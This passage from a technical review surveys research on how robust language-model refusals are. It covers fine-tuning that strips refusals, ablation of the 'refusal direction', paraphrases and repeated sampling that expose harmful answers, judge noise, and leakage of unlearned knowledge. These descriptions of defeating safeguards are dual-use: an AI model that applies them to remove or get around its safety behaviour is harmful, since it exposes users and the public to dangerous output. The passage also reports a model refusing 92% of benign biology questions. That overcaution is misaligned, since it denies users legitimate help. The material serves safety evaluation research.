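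The comparison with Meta's release avoids this problem. The log-odds of a harmful answer rose by about 3.8 in that model and by at least 6.5 in the copy with 256 extra examples, although both received the same fine-tuning. These figures are also averages over requests, but the copy with 256 examples was again the worst when Guo and colleagues used a second dataset and when they repeated both tests with Qwen 2.5 7B. The fine-tuning method also matters. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, Meta's release gave harmful answers 2.4% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the copy with 256 examples.

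The gradient's direction before fine-tuning starts helps predict the damage, but a favorable direction gave only limited protection when Guo and colleagues tested it. They chose the 100 harmless examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. For the copy with 256 extra examples, harmful answers then reached 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for random examples. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers curvature as an explanation, since it can steer fine-tuning toward the weight changes that would harm safety even when fine-tuning starts out perpendicular to them. The paper derives that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would do sixteen times the damage.

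Some measures of sensitivity can also make a behavior look more robust than it is. Guo and colleagues measured how steeply the log-probability of refusing, ln r, changes with the weights, and found that refusal training had cut this measure by a factor of about 100 in most layers. But the gradient of ln r is (1 − r)·∇z, which shrinks toward zero as refusals become certain, however sensitive the logit z remains. Their measure squares the gradient, so making failures ten times rarer would by itself lower it about a hundredfold.

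### The refusal direction

Researchers have also looked inside models for what produces a refusal. Each layer of a language model outputs a vector of numbers called activations. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged these vectors over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages a "refusal direction". According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), they found that removing the part of the activations along this one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding more of it made the models refuse harmless ones.

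This partly supports the one-number model, since a single internal quantity seems to control many refusals at once. It also shows that a behavior can be highly consistent and still depend on very little inside the model.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. As *Minionese* (2026) summarizes it, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. A model tricked into complying may therefore still represent the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, although steering the model along any of them had much the same effect on its behavior.

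The structure also depends on the training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared models that had learned 8 or 16 different refusal openings. Removing one direction cut the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points with 8 openings, but by at most 37.5 points with 16. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trained several working directions into each of three models, and found four to six directions per model that could induce refusals on their own. Two models can therefore have the same refusal rate even if one depends on a single direction and the other on five, and resampling the unmodified models wouldn't show which is which.

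It is less clear that having more directions makes refusals survive fine-tuning. In *Skin-Deep*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed candidate directions at a single layer in six models. Refusals clearly dropped in four of them, though the direction that worked varied by model. Gemma 2 9B kept refusing at least 92% of requests whichever direction they removed. After fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples, it also complied with the fewest harmful requests, 68% on average, while the four other models that had started out safe complied with all of them. But Gemma had reached 100% after some smaller amounts of fine-tuning, so its better result at 200 examples is weak evidence of durability.

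*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested whether protecting the parts of a model where refusal seems to reside would preserve it. Six models that had refused 91–100% of harmful requests refused almost none after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The researchers found the depth at which restoring the original activations brought refusals back, froze every layer up to that point, and repeated the fine-tuning. Refusals still fell to 4% or less, because fine-tuning removed them by changing the layers above instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting the original refusal direction back into the damaged layers recovered little of the behavior. The direction is useful for switching refusals on and off in a finished model, but it doesn't show how hard they are to remove by training.

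A model can also stop refusing without losing everything behind its refusals. After the harmless fine-tuning in Guo and colleagues' experiment, an internal signal for refusal still grew stronger across the layers, but a signal for complying outweighed it. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to zero. If depth means how much of the original training remains in the model, fine-tuning can remove a behavior while leaving much of its depth.

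### A common cause for both kinds of failure

Qi and colleagues traced failures under sampling and failures under fine-tuning to the same cause, and did not present their results as a case against measuring depth by resampling. If only the first few tokens of a response prevent a harmful answer, either an unlucky sample or a few steps of fine-tuning can get past them. A model with greater token depth should then do better on both, and resampling would be a useful indirect sign of durability.

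They tested this by deepening the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The new training data included 256 harmful requests. Half the time the model learned to refuse from the start, and half the time it learned to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful, and its win rate against an older model on a general test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The table gives the share of harmful answers under different tests.

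| Test | Original | Deepened |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening of 5 tokens in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening of 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Worst answer across many sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |

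Robustness to sampling and robustness to fine-tuning did improve together, which is evidence that consistency and depth are linked, but the improvement was uneven. Deepening nearly eliminated the damage from harmless fine-tuning, while harmful fine-tuning still succeeded more than half the time, as expected, since complete harmful answers train the later tokens as well as the first ones. The comparison was with the original model, so some of the gain may have come simply from more refusal training.

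A second experiment supports the claim about the first tokens more directly. Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning loss to strongly limit changes to the first five tokens and weakly limit changes to later ones. After harmful fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 86.2% when the weak limit applied at every position. This defense can help a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but it can't protect an open-weight model, because the attacker chooses the loss.

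The same account includes a case where consistency does harm. Chat models open many harmless answers with the same cheerful phrase, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", and assign it high probability. When fine-tuning examples skip the phrase and start with the answer, the loss at the first tokens is large, and so are the updates. Qi and colleagues suggest that these updates also weaken refusals. On the database queries, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 13.6% in the first ten steps and was only 14.9% after more than 600. If they are right, very uniform wording in harmless answers makes refusals more fragile.

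Later methods have extended token depth further, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse partway through an answer. When 500 tokens of a harmful answer were already written, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary model. They concluded that such training moves the point of failure deeper without removing it. Their own method doesn't change the weights. Partway through an answer, it inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and checks the model's activations there for signs of harm. This caught nearly all harmful answers at every length they tried, up to 2,500 tokens, even in models that would otherwise have kept writing.

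Other researchers have changed the training itself. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how much safety training lowers the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. At positions 20 to 100, the average reduction grew from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical harmful token became about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model, rather than 27 times. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety and reports high divergence from the starting model throughout its answers to harmful requests, with little change on ordinary ones.

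*ShallowDefend* (2026) studies a model that writes a short assessment of the request before committing to an answer. The divergence from safety training peaks near the decision and fades afterward, so the rest of the answer looks shallow by the usual measure. Yet overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, and the training also made the reply itself harder to subvert. A small divergence late in an answer may therefore mean that the model has already decided how to respond, and token depth alone does not fully measure how robust a refusal is.

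## How often refusals fail when the same request is repeated

Most safety tests send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Researchers who repeat the requests find failures they would have missed with a single try. The number they find depends on how many answers they sample, how they label them and the exact wording of each request.

### Twenty answers to each of 876 requests

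Larsen tested four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed starts off the random draws, so a new seed gives a fresh answer. A judge labeled all 70,080 answers as refusals, partial compliance or full compliance.

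Larsen's stability index is the share of a request's 20 answers that have the most common label. A request counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8.

| Model | Average stability index | Requests with mixed labels | Unstable requests | Answers that refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 6.7% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 12.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 10.4% | 79.3% |
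| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 11.8% | 92.5% |

Gemma 3 made the most consistent decisions but refused least often, while Qwen 3 refused most often and had the largest share of requests with mixed labels. A more consistent model therefore isn't necessarily safer, though four models are too few to show a general pattern.

The share of requests with mixed labels also depends on how many answers the tester draws. If a model complies with a request once in 100 answers, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one failure. If it complies once in 1,000, the chance is 2%. For requests that a model complied with at least once, Larsen calculated that the median expected wait for the first compliant answer was two attempts. That figure leaves out nearly all the requests with rare failures, because 20 answers would seldom reveal them.

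Decisions were less stable at higher temperatures. On average across the four models, the share of requests whose five answers had mixed labels rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The average stability index within each temperature fell only from 0.977 to 0.942, which makes sense if most requests are far from a 50% chance of refusal. None of the temperatures was above 1, so the experiment couldn't reveal rare failures by flattening the probabilities.

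Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial compliance. With three labels (refusal, partial compliance and full compliance), an average of 24.9% of requests had mixed results. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and to 11.4% when it was counted as refusal. The last figure, about one request in nine, is the relevant one for a developer who worries only about full compliance.

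### Unclear rules or weak training

Requests to reproduce copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the requests into categories by keyword and found 112 about copyright. Their average stability index was 0.568, and 89.3% were unstable. The unstable share was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for self-harm, although that category had only 15 requests.

About 100 copyright requests were therefore unstable. One of Larsen's two judges found about 125 unstable requests in the whole set for Llama 3.1 8B, so copyright may account for most of the instability despite making up only an eighth of the requests. The exact share is uncertain because the counts for copyright, hacking and misinformation add up to slightly more than 125.

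A model may refuse copyright requests inconsistently for reasons unrelated to weak training, so the inconsistency may not mean that the behavior is shallow. Requests can fall anywhere between quoting two lines of a song, which is usually acceptable, and reproducing a whole book, which isn't. If the model is trained to refuse in some examples and comply in others, it can learn an intermediate refusal rate very thoroughly, and more training of the same kind would leave that rate unchanged. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) similarly object that the AdvBench test set contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places and that some developers may not want their models to refuse. They recommend testing only requests that most or all developers consider harmful.

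If a model refuses a request about half the time, fine-tuning should easily change that behavior, whatever the cause. But if the cause is an unclear rule, the inconsistency reveals little about how firmly the model refuses to help build a weapon. Unclear rules probably don't explain all the instability, since a fifth of the hacking requests were unstable too, though some of those may also have legitimate uses, such as testing a company's own security. Requests with plainly alarming words were somewhat more stable than others, but the correlation was weak (0.18).

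### Hardware noise

Rounding differences on the server and inconsistency in the judge can each cause label changes like those Larsen found at temperature zero, and other researchers have studied the two causes separately.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, used greedy decoding on small models and varied how many requests the server processed together. In the first experiment, the automated scorer's labels changed in 0.51% of safety tests and 0.14% of tests of ordinary abilities. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as compliance. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

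A follow-up on 15 models found rates from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. The type of safety training had no detectable association with how often a model's decision changed. The best predictor was how often the model's wording changed, with a correlation of 0.91.

To confirm the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the sensitive cases on the same machine with two versions of the arithmetic. The standard version changed 22 labels, while a version designed to give the same result for every batch size changed none and left the text of the answers identical. Hardware noise can therefore change labels, but it rarely did so in these models, and a tester who controls the server can remove it. The evidence on the main mechanism comes from models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and one person did all the manual checking.

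### Judge noise

Judges are a larger source of error. Larsen's judge gave mixed labels to about 6% of Qwen 2.5 7B's sets of identical answers, but to only 1 of 643 such sets from Llama 3.1 8B. If the Qwen rate held for all 876 requests, the judge alone would produce about 51 of the 81 label changes Larsen counted for Qwen at temperature zero. For Llama, the same calculation gives one or two out of about 45. These are rough extrapolations, since answers that never vary may be easier or harder to label than the rest. Only nine of the Qwen changes certainly came from the judge.

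Larsen had left the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found the same oversight in a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. On borderline answers, up to about half of 20 repeated verdicts disagreed. Setting the judge's temperature to zero helped, but the verdict still changed for one or two of seven borderline items, even when the judge could choose only the most probable token. Newer Claude Opus models don't accept temperature settings, so this partial remedy isn't available when they are the judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and as little as 70% at temperature 1.

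A judge can label answers consistently and still be wrong. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label the answers from two of the models as well, and it agreed with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 89.1% of 35,005 answers. Both judges labeled most answers as refusals, which raises the overall rate, and they agreed much less often about compliance. Of the 2,915 answers that Claude labeled as full compliance, Llama gave the same label to fewer than half and labeled 940 as refusals. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the share of requests with mixed labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter can discard real changes in behavior along with labeling errors, because judges tend to disagree about borderline answers.

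Some of the instability must still come from the models. The judge's settings were the same throughout, so its randomness alone can't explain why mixed labels were more than twice as common at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.

### Failure rates for whole models

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) borrows its approach from reliability engineering, where testers run many copies of a part under stress to estimate how often it will fail. The main test gave four models the same 90 requests, five from each of 18 risk categories, and each model answered every request 100 times at temperature zero. For two of the models, Google's small Gemma 3N and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Broadwater calculated the failure rate under three definitions.

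| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma failed between 2.5 and 11 times as often as gpt-oss, depending on the definition of failure. Under the judge's instructions, the wider definitions included answers that gave no harmful help but didn't openly decline.

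Broadwater argues that the larger number of samples exposed this difference between the two models, which had nearly equal safety scores (0.978 and 0.989) in a quick test of three answers per request. But more samples make an average more precise without changing its expected value. On the same scale, the labels from the longer test give scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for gpt-oss. Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences between the two tests, so something else probably changed, perhaps how the judge scored answers. More samples do lower the share of requests with no failures, and this share fell for all four models.

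The effect of temperature suggests that failures were concentrated on certain requests. In a preliminary test, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. If every request had the same failure probability, the log-odds formula would predict a rise from 6.8% at 0.7 to about 14% at 1. The smaller rise would be expected if the model almost always failed on a few requests and almost never failed on most others. In that case, the average failure rate would describe very few individual requests.

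The failure rate for gpt-oss fell as temperature increased, from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were incoherent text, so the most likely explanation is that it produced less incoherent text at higher temperatures, not that its refusals became firmer.

### A hundred answers to fifty requests

Labeling errors matter more when one bad answer out of many is enough to count against a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, with no change in wording. When they had drawn only one answer per request, none of their three labeling methods found a failure. The results for 100 answers depended on the method:

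| Labeling method | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the answer | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following detailed instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text that included words from the request. Even the Qwen3 figure would be hard to trust by itself, because a judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers would flag about half of the requests after 100 attempts each. The researcher's reading largely matched Qwen3's labels, which makes it more credible that the model complied with around 40% of the requests at least once.

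Nguyen and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9 and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. This truncation may have hidden further failures.

Nguyen and colleagues offer the hypothesis, for further study, that ordinary safety training may give "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". This description fits their results, but it would also fit any behavior that developers train by shifting probabilities, including one that is very hard to remove. A refusal that sometimes fails is therefore not necessarily shallow.

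### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreaks, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models at temperature 1. A small language model trained for the purpose scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

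| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of requests with a harmful answer rose from 5 to about 232. For Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it rose from 1 to about 56. These figures count requests, so a request with one harmful answer in 10,000 counts as much as one with 5,000. Requests with no harmful answers aren't necessarily safe either, because zero failures in 10,000 samples is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 3 in 10,000.

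The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied under greedy decoding. With a modest number of samples, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after about 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed.

Suppose one model fails on average once in 100 answers on 60% of requests and never on the rest, while another fails once in 2,000 answers on 75% of requests and never on the rest. After 100 attempts at each request, the first model will have failed at least once on about 38% of requests and the second on about 4%. After 10,000 attempts, the figures will be about 60% and 75%. A single ranking of models by consistency can be misleading, since one model may have more requests that can fail while another fails more often on each. Comparing consistency with durability requires the failure probability for each request, including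 the very small ones.

### Estimating rare failures from a steered model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes over 3 million answers per model. Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer, based on importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, then correct the results for the alteration.

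The correction uses the probability of each sampled answer under both versions. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered copy gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers x₁ … xₖ drawn from the altered copy, the estimate is

failure probability ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples and the altered copy gives one in half of its samples. A thousand samples from the copy will include about 500 harmful answers. On average, each of these is 5,000 times less probable under the original model, so it gets a weight of 0.0002 instead of 1. The 500 weights add up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of 0.0001. A thousand samples from the original model would probably have included no harmful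 answers.

On average, the estimate is exactly right as long as the altered copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. How much it varies from one set of samples to the next depends on how the researchers alter the model. Angell and colleagues started by weakening the model's refusal direction, which makes refusals less likely. At every layer, they replaced the activations v with

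v − λ (r · v) r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 removes the direction completely. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers, but these may be unlike the harmful answers that the original model would give. A few of them then get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable.

Two adjustments keep the steered copy closer to the original model. The first blends the two models' next-token probabilities. The second uses the steered copy for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest. Token probabilities after the switch are then identical and cancel, so the weight depends only on the opening. The second adjustment should work particularly well for refusals with little token depth, since the original model will often continue a harmful answer once it has begun.

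The researchers chose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point by sampling answers to a tenth of the requests under many random settings. They kept the harmful answers, weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them, and chose the settings that made those answers most probable. They used the same settings for every request.

With 1,000 samples per request, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues estimate that it is 10 to 20 times more efficient than ordinary sampling. The method also worked for two other unwanted behaviors, flattering the user and making up facts. They tested each behavior with 20 questions on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

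The smallest estimates are the least certain. Ordinary sampling can check a failure probability of one in 1,000, but not the 5 in a trillion that Angell and colleagues estimated for one request to Phi-4. Their comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answers. If the altered copy hardly ever produces some kind of harmful answer that the original gives occasionally, most estimates will be too low, and the samples can't be used to detect the error.

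Still, this is the most useful measurement so far for testing whether consistency predicts durability. It gives the failure log-odds for each request, including many for which ordinary sampling would find no failures. Its main practical obstacle is that it requires access to the model's weights.

### Could judge errors explain the result?

The judge assesses 10,000 answers to each request, so even rare mistakes can make refusals appear to fail often. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found almost exactly this share for Qwen 2.5 7B.

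The result for Olmo 3 helps limit the possible error. The judge flagged 17.9% of Olmo's requests, and even if every harmful label was a mistake, its error rate would be only about one in 50,000. If the judge was no more error-prone on the other models, it wrongly flagged at most 17.9% of their requests. Allowing for that, Llama 3.1 8B still gave a harmful answer to at least 68% of the requests, Qwen 2.5 7B to at least 56% and Phi-4 to at least 11%.

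This argument is weakest in assuming that the judge errs equally on all models. Larsen's judge was much less consistent on Qwen's answers than on Llama's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares judges' verdicts with 6,642 labels checked by people and reports that accuracy can fall to near chance when models write in different styles, attacks distort their answers and the requests are ambiguous. Angell and colleagues' requests involved no attacks, but the other two problems remain.

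Differences in how models refuse could make judge errors more or less common. A long refusal that discusses the topic gives a judge more to misread than a one-line apology. A model that often repeats the same short refusal also gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake, provided the judge always gives identical text the same score. Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to most of Larsen's requests at temperature zero, so judge errors may account for less of its 74% than of Qwen's 64%. People reading a random sample of the flagged answers from each model would test this much better than any of these calculations.

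Answers classed as "harmful" also vary widely in severity. In one example with a score of 0.75, Llama 3.1 8B warned that making a fake passport was illegal and then listed general steps "for educational purposes". The model did not refuse, but its answer may not help a forger much.

### The same request in other words

Resampling repeats a request in the same words, but real users word the same request in different ways. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the target model. They used importance sampling to estimate the failure probability for each version. Rewording often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. The table shows two of the requests they selected at random.

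| Subject of the request | Model | Failure probability, original wording | Failure probability, worst of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5 in a trillion | 0.15% |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 in 10 million | 0.14% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 in 10 million | 19% |
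| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 in 10 million | 28% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, so the researchers checked it with ordinary sampling. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. For Llama 3.1 8B, 11% of the original requests and 61% of the paraphrases produced at least one harmful answer. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

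Some paraphrases may have changed the meaning as well as the words. The one that worked best on Phi-4 and Qwen was a question about how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", which someone studying propaganda might ask. Angell and colleagues judged the paraphrases to be generally equivalent to the originals, but a small shift in apparent intent could strongly affect the response of a model trained to detect intent.

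This sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for the idea that a single failure probability measures how deep a refusal is. For the xenophobia request, Phi-4's refusal log-odds fell from 13.9 to 1.5 when the wording changed. In the one-number model of fine-tuning, with the same step size as before, the original wording would take about 149 steps to reach even odds, but the paraphrase would take only 22. Yet the two versions ask for nearly the same thing, and fine-tuning on either would probably weaken the refusal of both. To predict durability, a tester would at least need to average the log-odds over many wordings. High consistency on one wording is also weak evidence of input breadth.

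### Frontier models

The models in these large tests are small, and most are at least a year old. No published test appears to draw thousands of answers to one unchanged request from the strongest commercial models. The available studies of these models use far fewer answers and often change the wording of the request as well.

Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *BLINDSPOT*, tested models as agents that could use tools and take actions. A simulated user tried to talk each agent into breaking a rule, for example by sending confidential data outside a company. The conversations averaged about 15 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 3% of cases when each case was run once and 11% when each was run ten times. The older GPT-4o failed in 23% and 51%, respectively.

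If every case had the same chance of failure, ten independent runs would have produced at least one failure in 26% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for GPT-4o. The actual figures are much lower, so failures must be concentrated in certain cases, as they seem to be in the smaller models. However, the simulated user wrote new messages in response to the agent, so the runs differed because of changes in the agent's input as well as random variation in the agent.

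*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested 300 requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, in about three wordings each. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the same decision on every wording for 87–89% of requests, and GPT-5.2 did so for 75%. Gondil also concluded that models are rarely undecided, because almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. But with three answers per request, the refusal rate can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one, so almost no request could have fallen in that range, whatever its true probability of refusal.

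Two other studies found that average refusal rates can hide large differences between requests or settings. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused about 95% of altered versions of harmful requests. For most of the original requests, the decision never changed, and the failures came from a minority of them. The models always refused requests for malware code.

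*RefusalBench* (2026) repeated biology questions five times each under a baseline and four other framings. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time in the baseline and 86.7% of the time under one of the other framings. Claude Opus 4.7 was far steadier, refusing 94% to 100% of the time in every framing. But it also refused 92% of the time on questions that the benchmark classed as benign, so it was consistent partly because it refused questions it should have answered.

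Commercial developers are much better placed to run the larger test. They have the weights that importance sampling requires, can set the temperature themselves, and know which requests their models are supposed to refuse.

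## What repeated sampling shows about unlearned knowledge

Refusal training only has to stop a model from sharing what it knows, while unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge. The two look alike from the outside because the model doesn't give the answer in either case. For unlearning, the question of depth is specifically whether the knowledge is still in the model.

Unlearning is also easier to score than refusal. The tester knows which fact the model should have forgotten and only has to check whether an answer contains it. The standard for complete success is a model trained from scratch without the data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) counts unlearning as successful if the unlearned model behaves like this retrained model. Retraining is too expensive for large commercial models, but researchers can do it on small benchmarks and use the result as a control.

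### Bounding the chance of a leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that tests that use greedy decoding miss knowledge that sampling reveals. They draw n answers to a question, give each a leakage score from 0 to 1, and calculate bounds on leakage that hold with probability 1 − α, whatever the model's output distribution.

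If the score is yes or no, they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the leak probability at which the chance of seeing no more leaks than were observed is only α. With their usual settings of n = 1,024 and α = 0.01, a question with no leaks gets a bound of 0.45%, and one with about 80 leaks gets 10%.

For graded scores, such as the overlap between an answer and the correct text, they bound the chance of exceeding a threshold x:

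P(score > x) ≤ (share of sampled answers above x) + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

The last term is 4.7% at the same settings, so when nothing leaks, this bound is about ten times looser than the yes-or-no bound, but it holds for every threshold at once. Scholten and colleagues derive similar bounds for the mean and the standard deviation. For everyday development, they suggest a quicker score, the sample mean plus two standard deviations, which comes without guarantees.

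Scholten and colleagues tried the yes-or-no bound on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, the knowledge appeared to be gone. With 1,024 sampled answers per question, the bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions, which means that roughly 8% or more of the answers to each of those questions contained the relevant keyword. The true figures may be higher, because they sampled with a top-p of 0.9, which removes unlikely tokens. But a model never trained on the books might also produce some of the keywords by chance, and they had no such model for comparison.

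### The most revealing of k answers

These measures describe what one answer is likely to contain, but a person who wants the forgotten fact can keep asking. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, therefore measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

When the score is yes or no, this is the chance of success within k attempts.

The obvious way to estimate it is to draw k answers and take the highest score, but the result varies a lot from one batch to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw more answers than they need, usually 200, and average the highest score over every possible group of k. If s₁ to sₙ are the scores in ascending order, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, their estimate is equivalent to

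leak@k ≈ Σⱼ sⱼ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k)

Suppose five answers score 0, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and k is 2. The highest score is 1 in four of the ten possible pairs, 0.5 in three, 0.2 in two and 0 in one, so the estimate is (4 + 1.5 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.59. The average score of a single answer is 0.34.

### Leakage on three benchmarks

The TOFU benchmark consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on all the pairs, applied several methods to make it forget 20 of the authors, and sampled its answers at a temperature of 1 without truncation. They counted an answer as a leak if a separate language model judged that it implied the correct answer.

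GradDiff trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely while preserving its other answers. NPO (negative preference optimization) does this relative to the original model, which makes the training more stable. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are newer methods. The table gives leak@k for each.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
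| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |

As with refusals, the failures are concentrated on some questions. If every question had NPO's average leak probability of 20.6%, eight attempts would have revealed 84% of the facts instead of 48%.

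The MUSE-News benchmark consists of questions about BBC news articles, and the score is the share of correct keywords that appear in the answer. For Llama 2 7B unlearned with NPO, the score rose from 0.23 with one answer to 0.94 with 128. With BLUR-NPO, it rose from 0.12 to 0.79.

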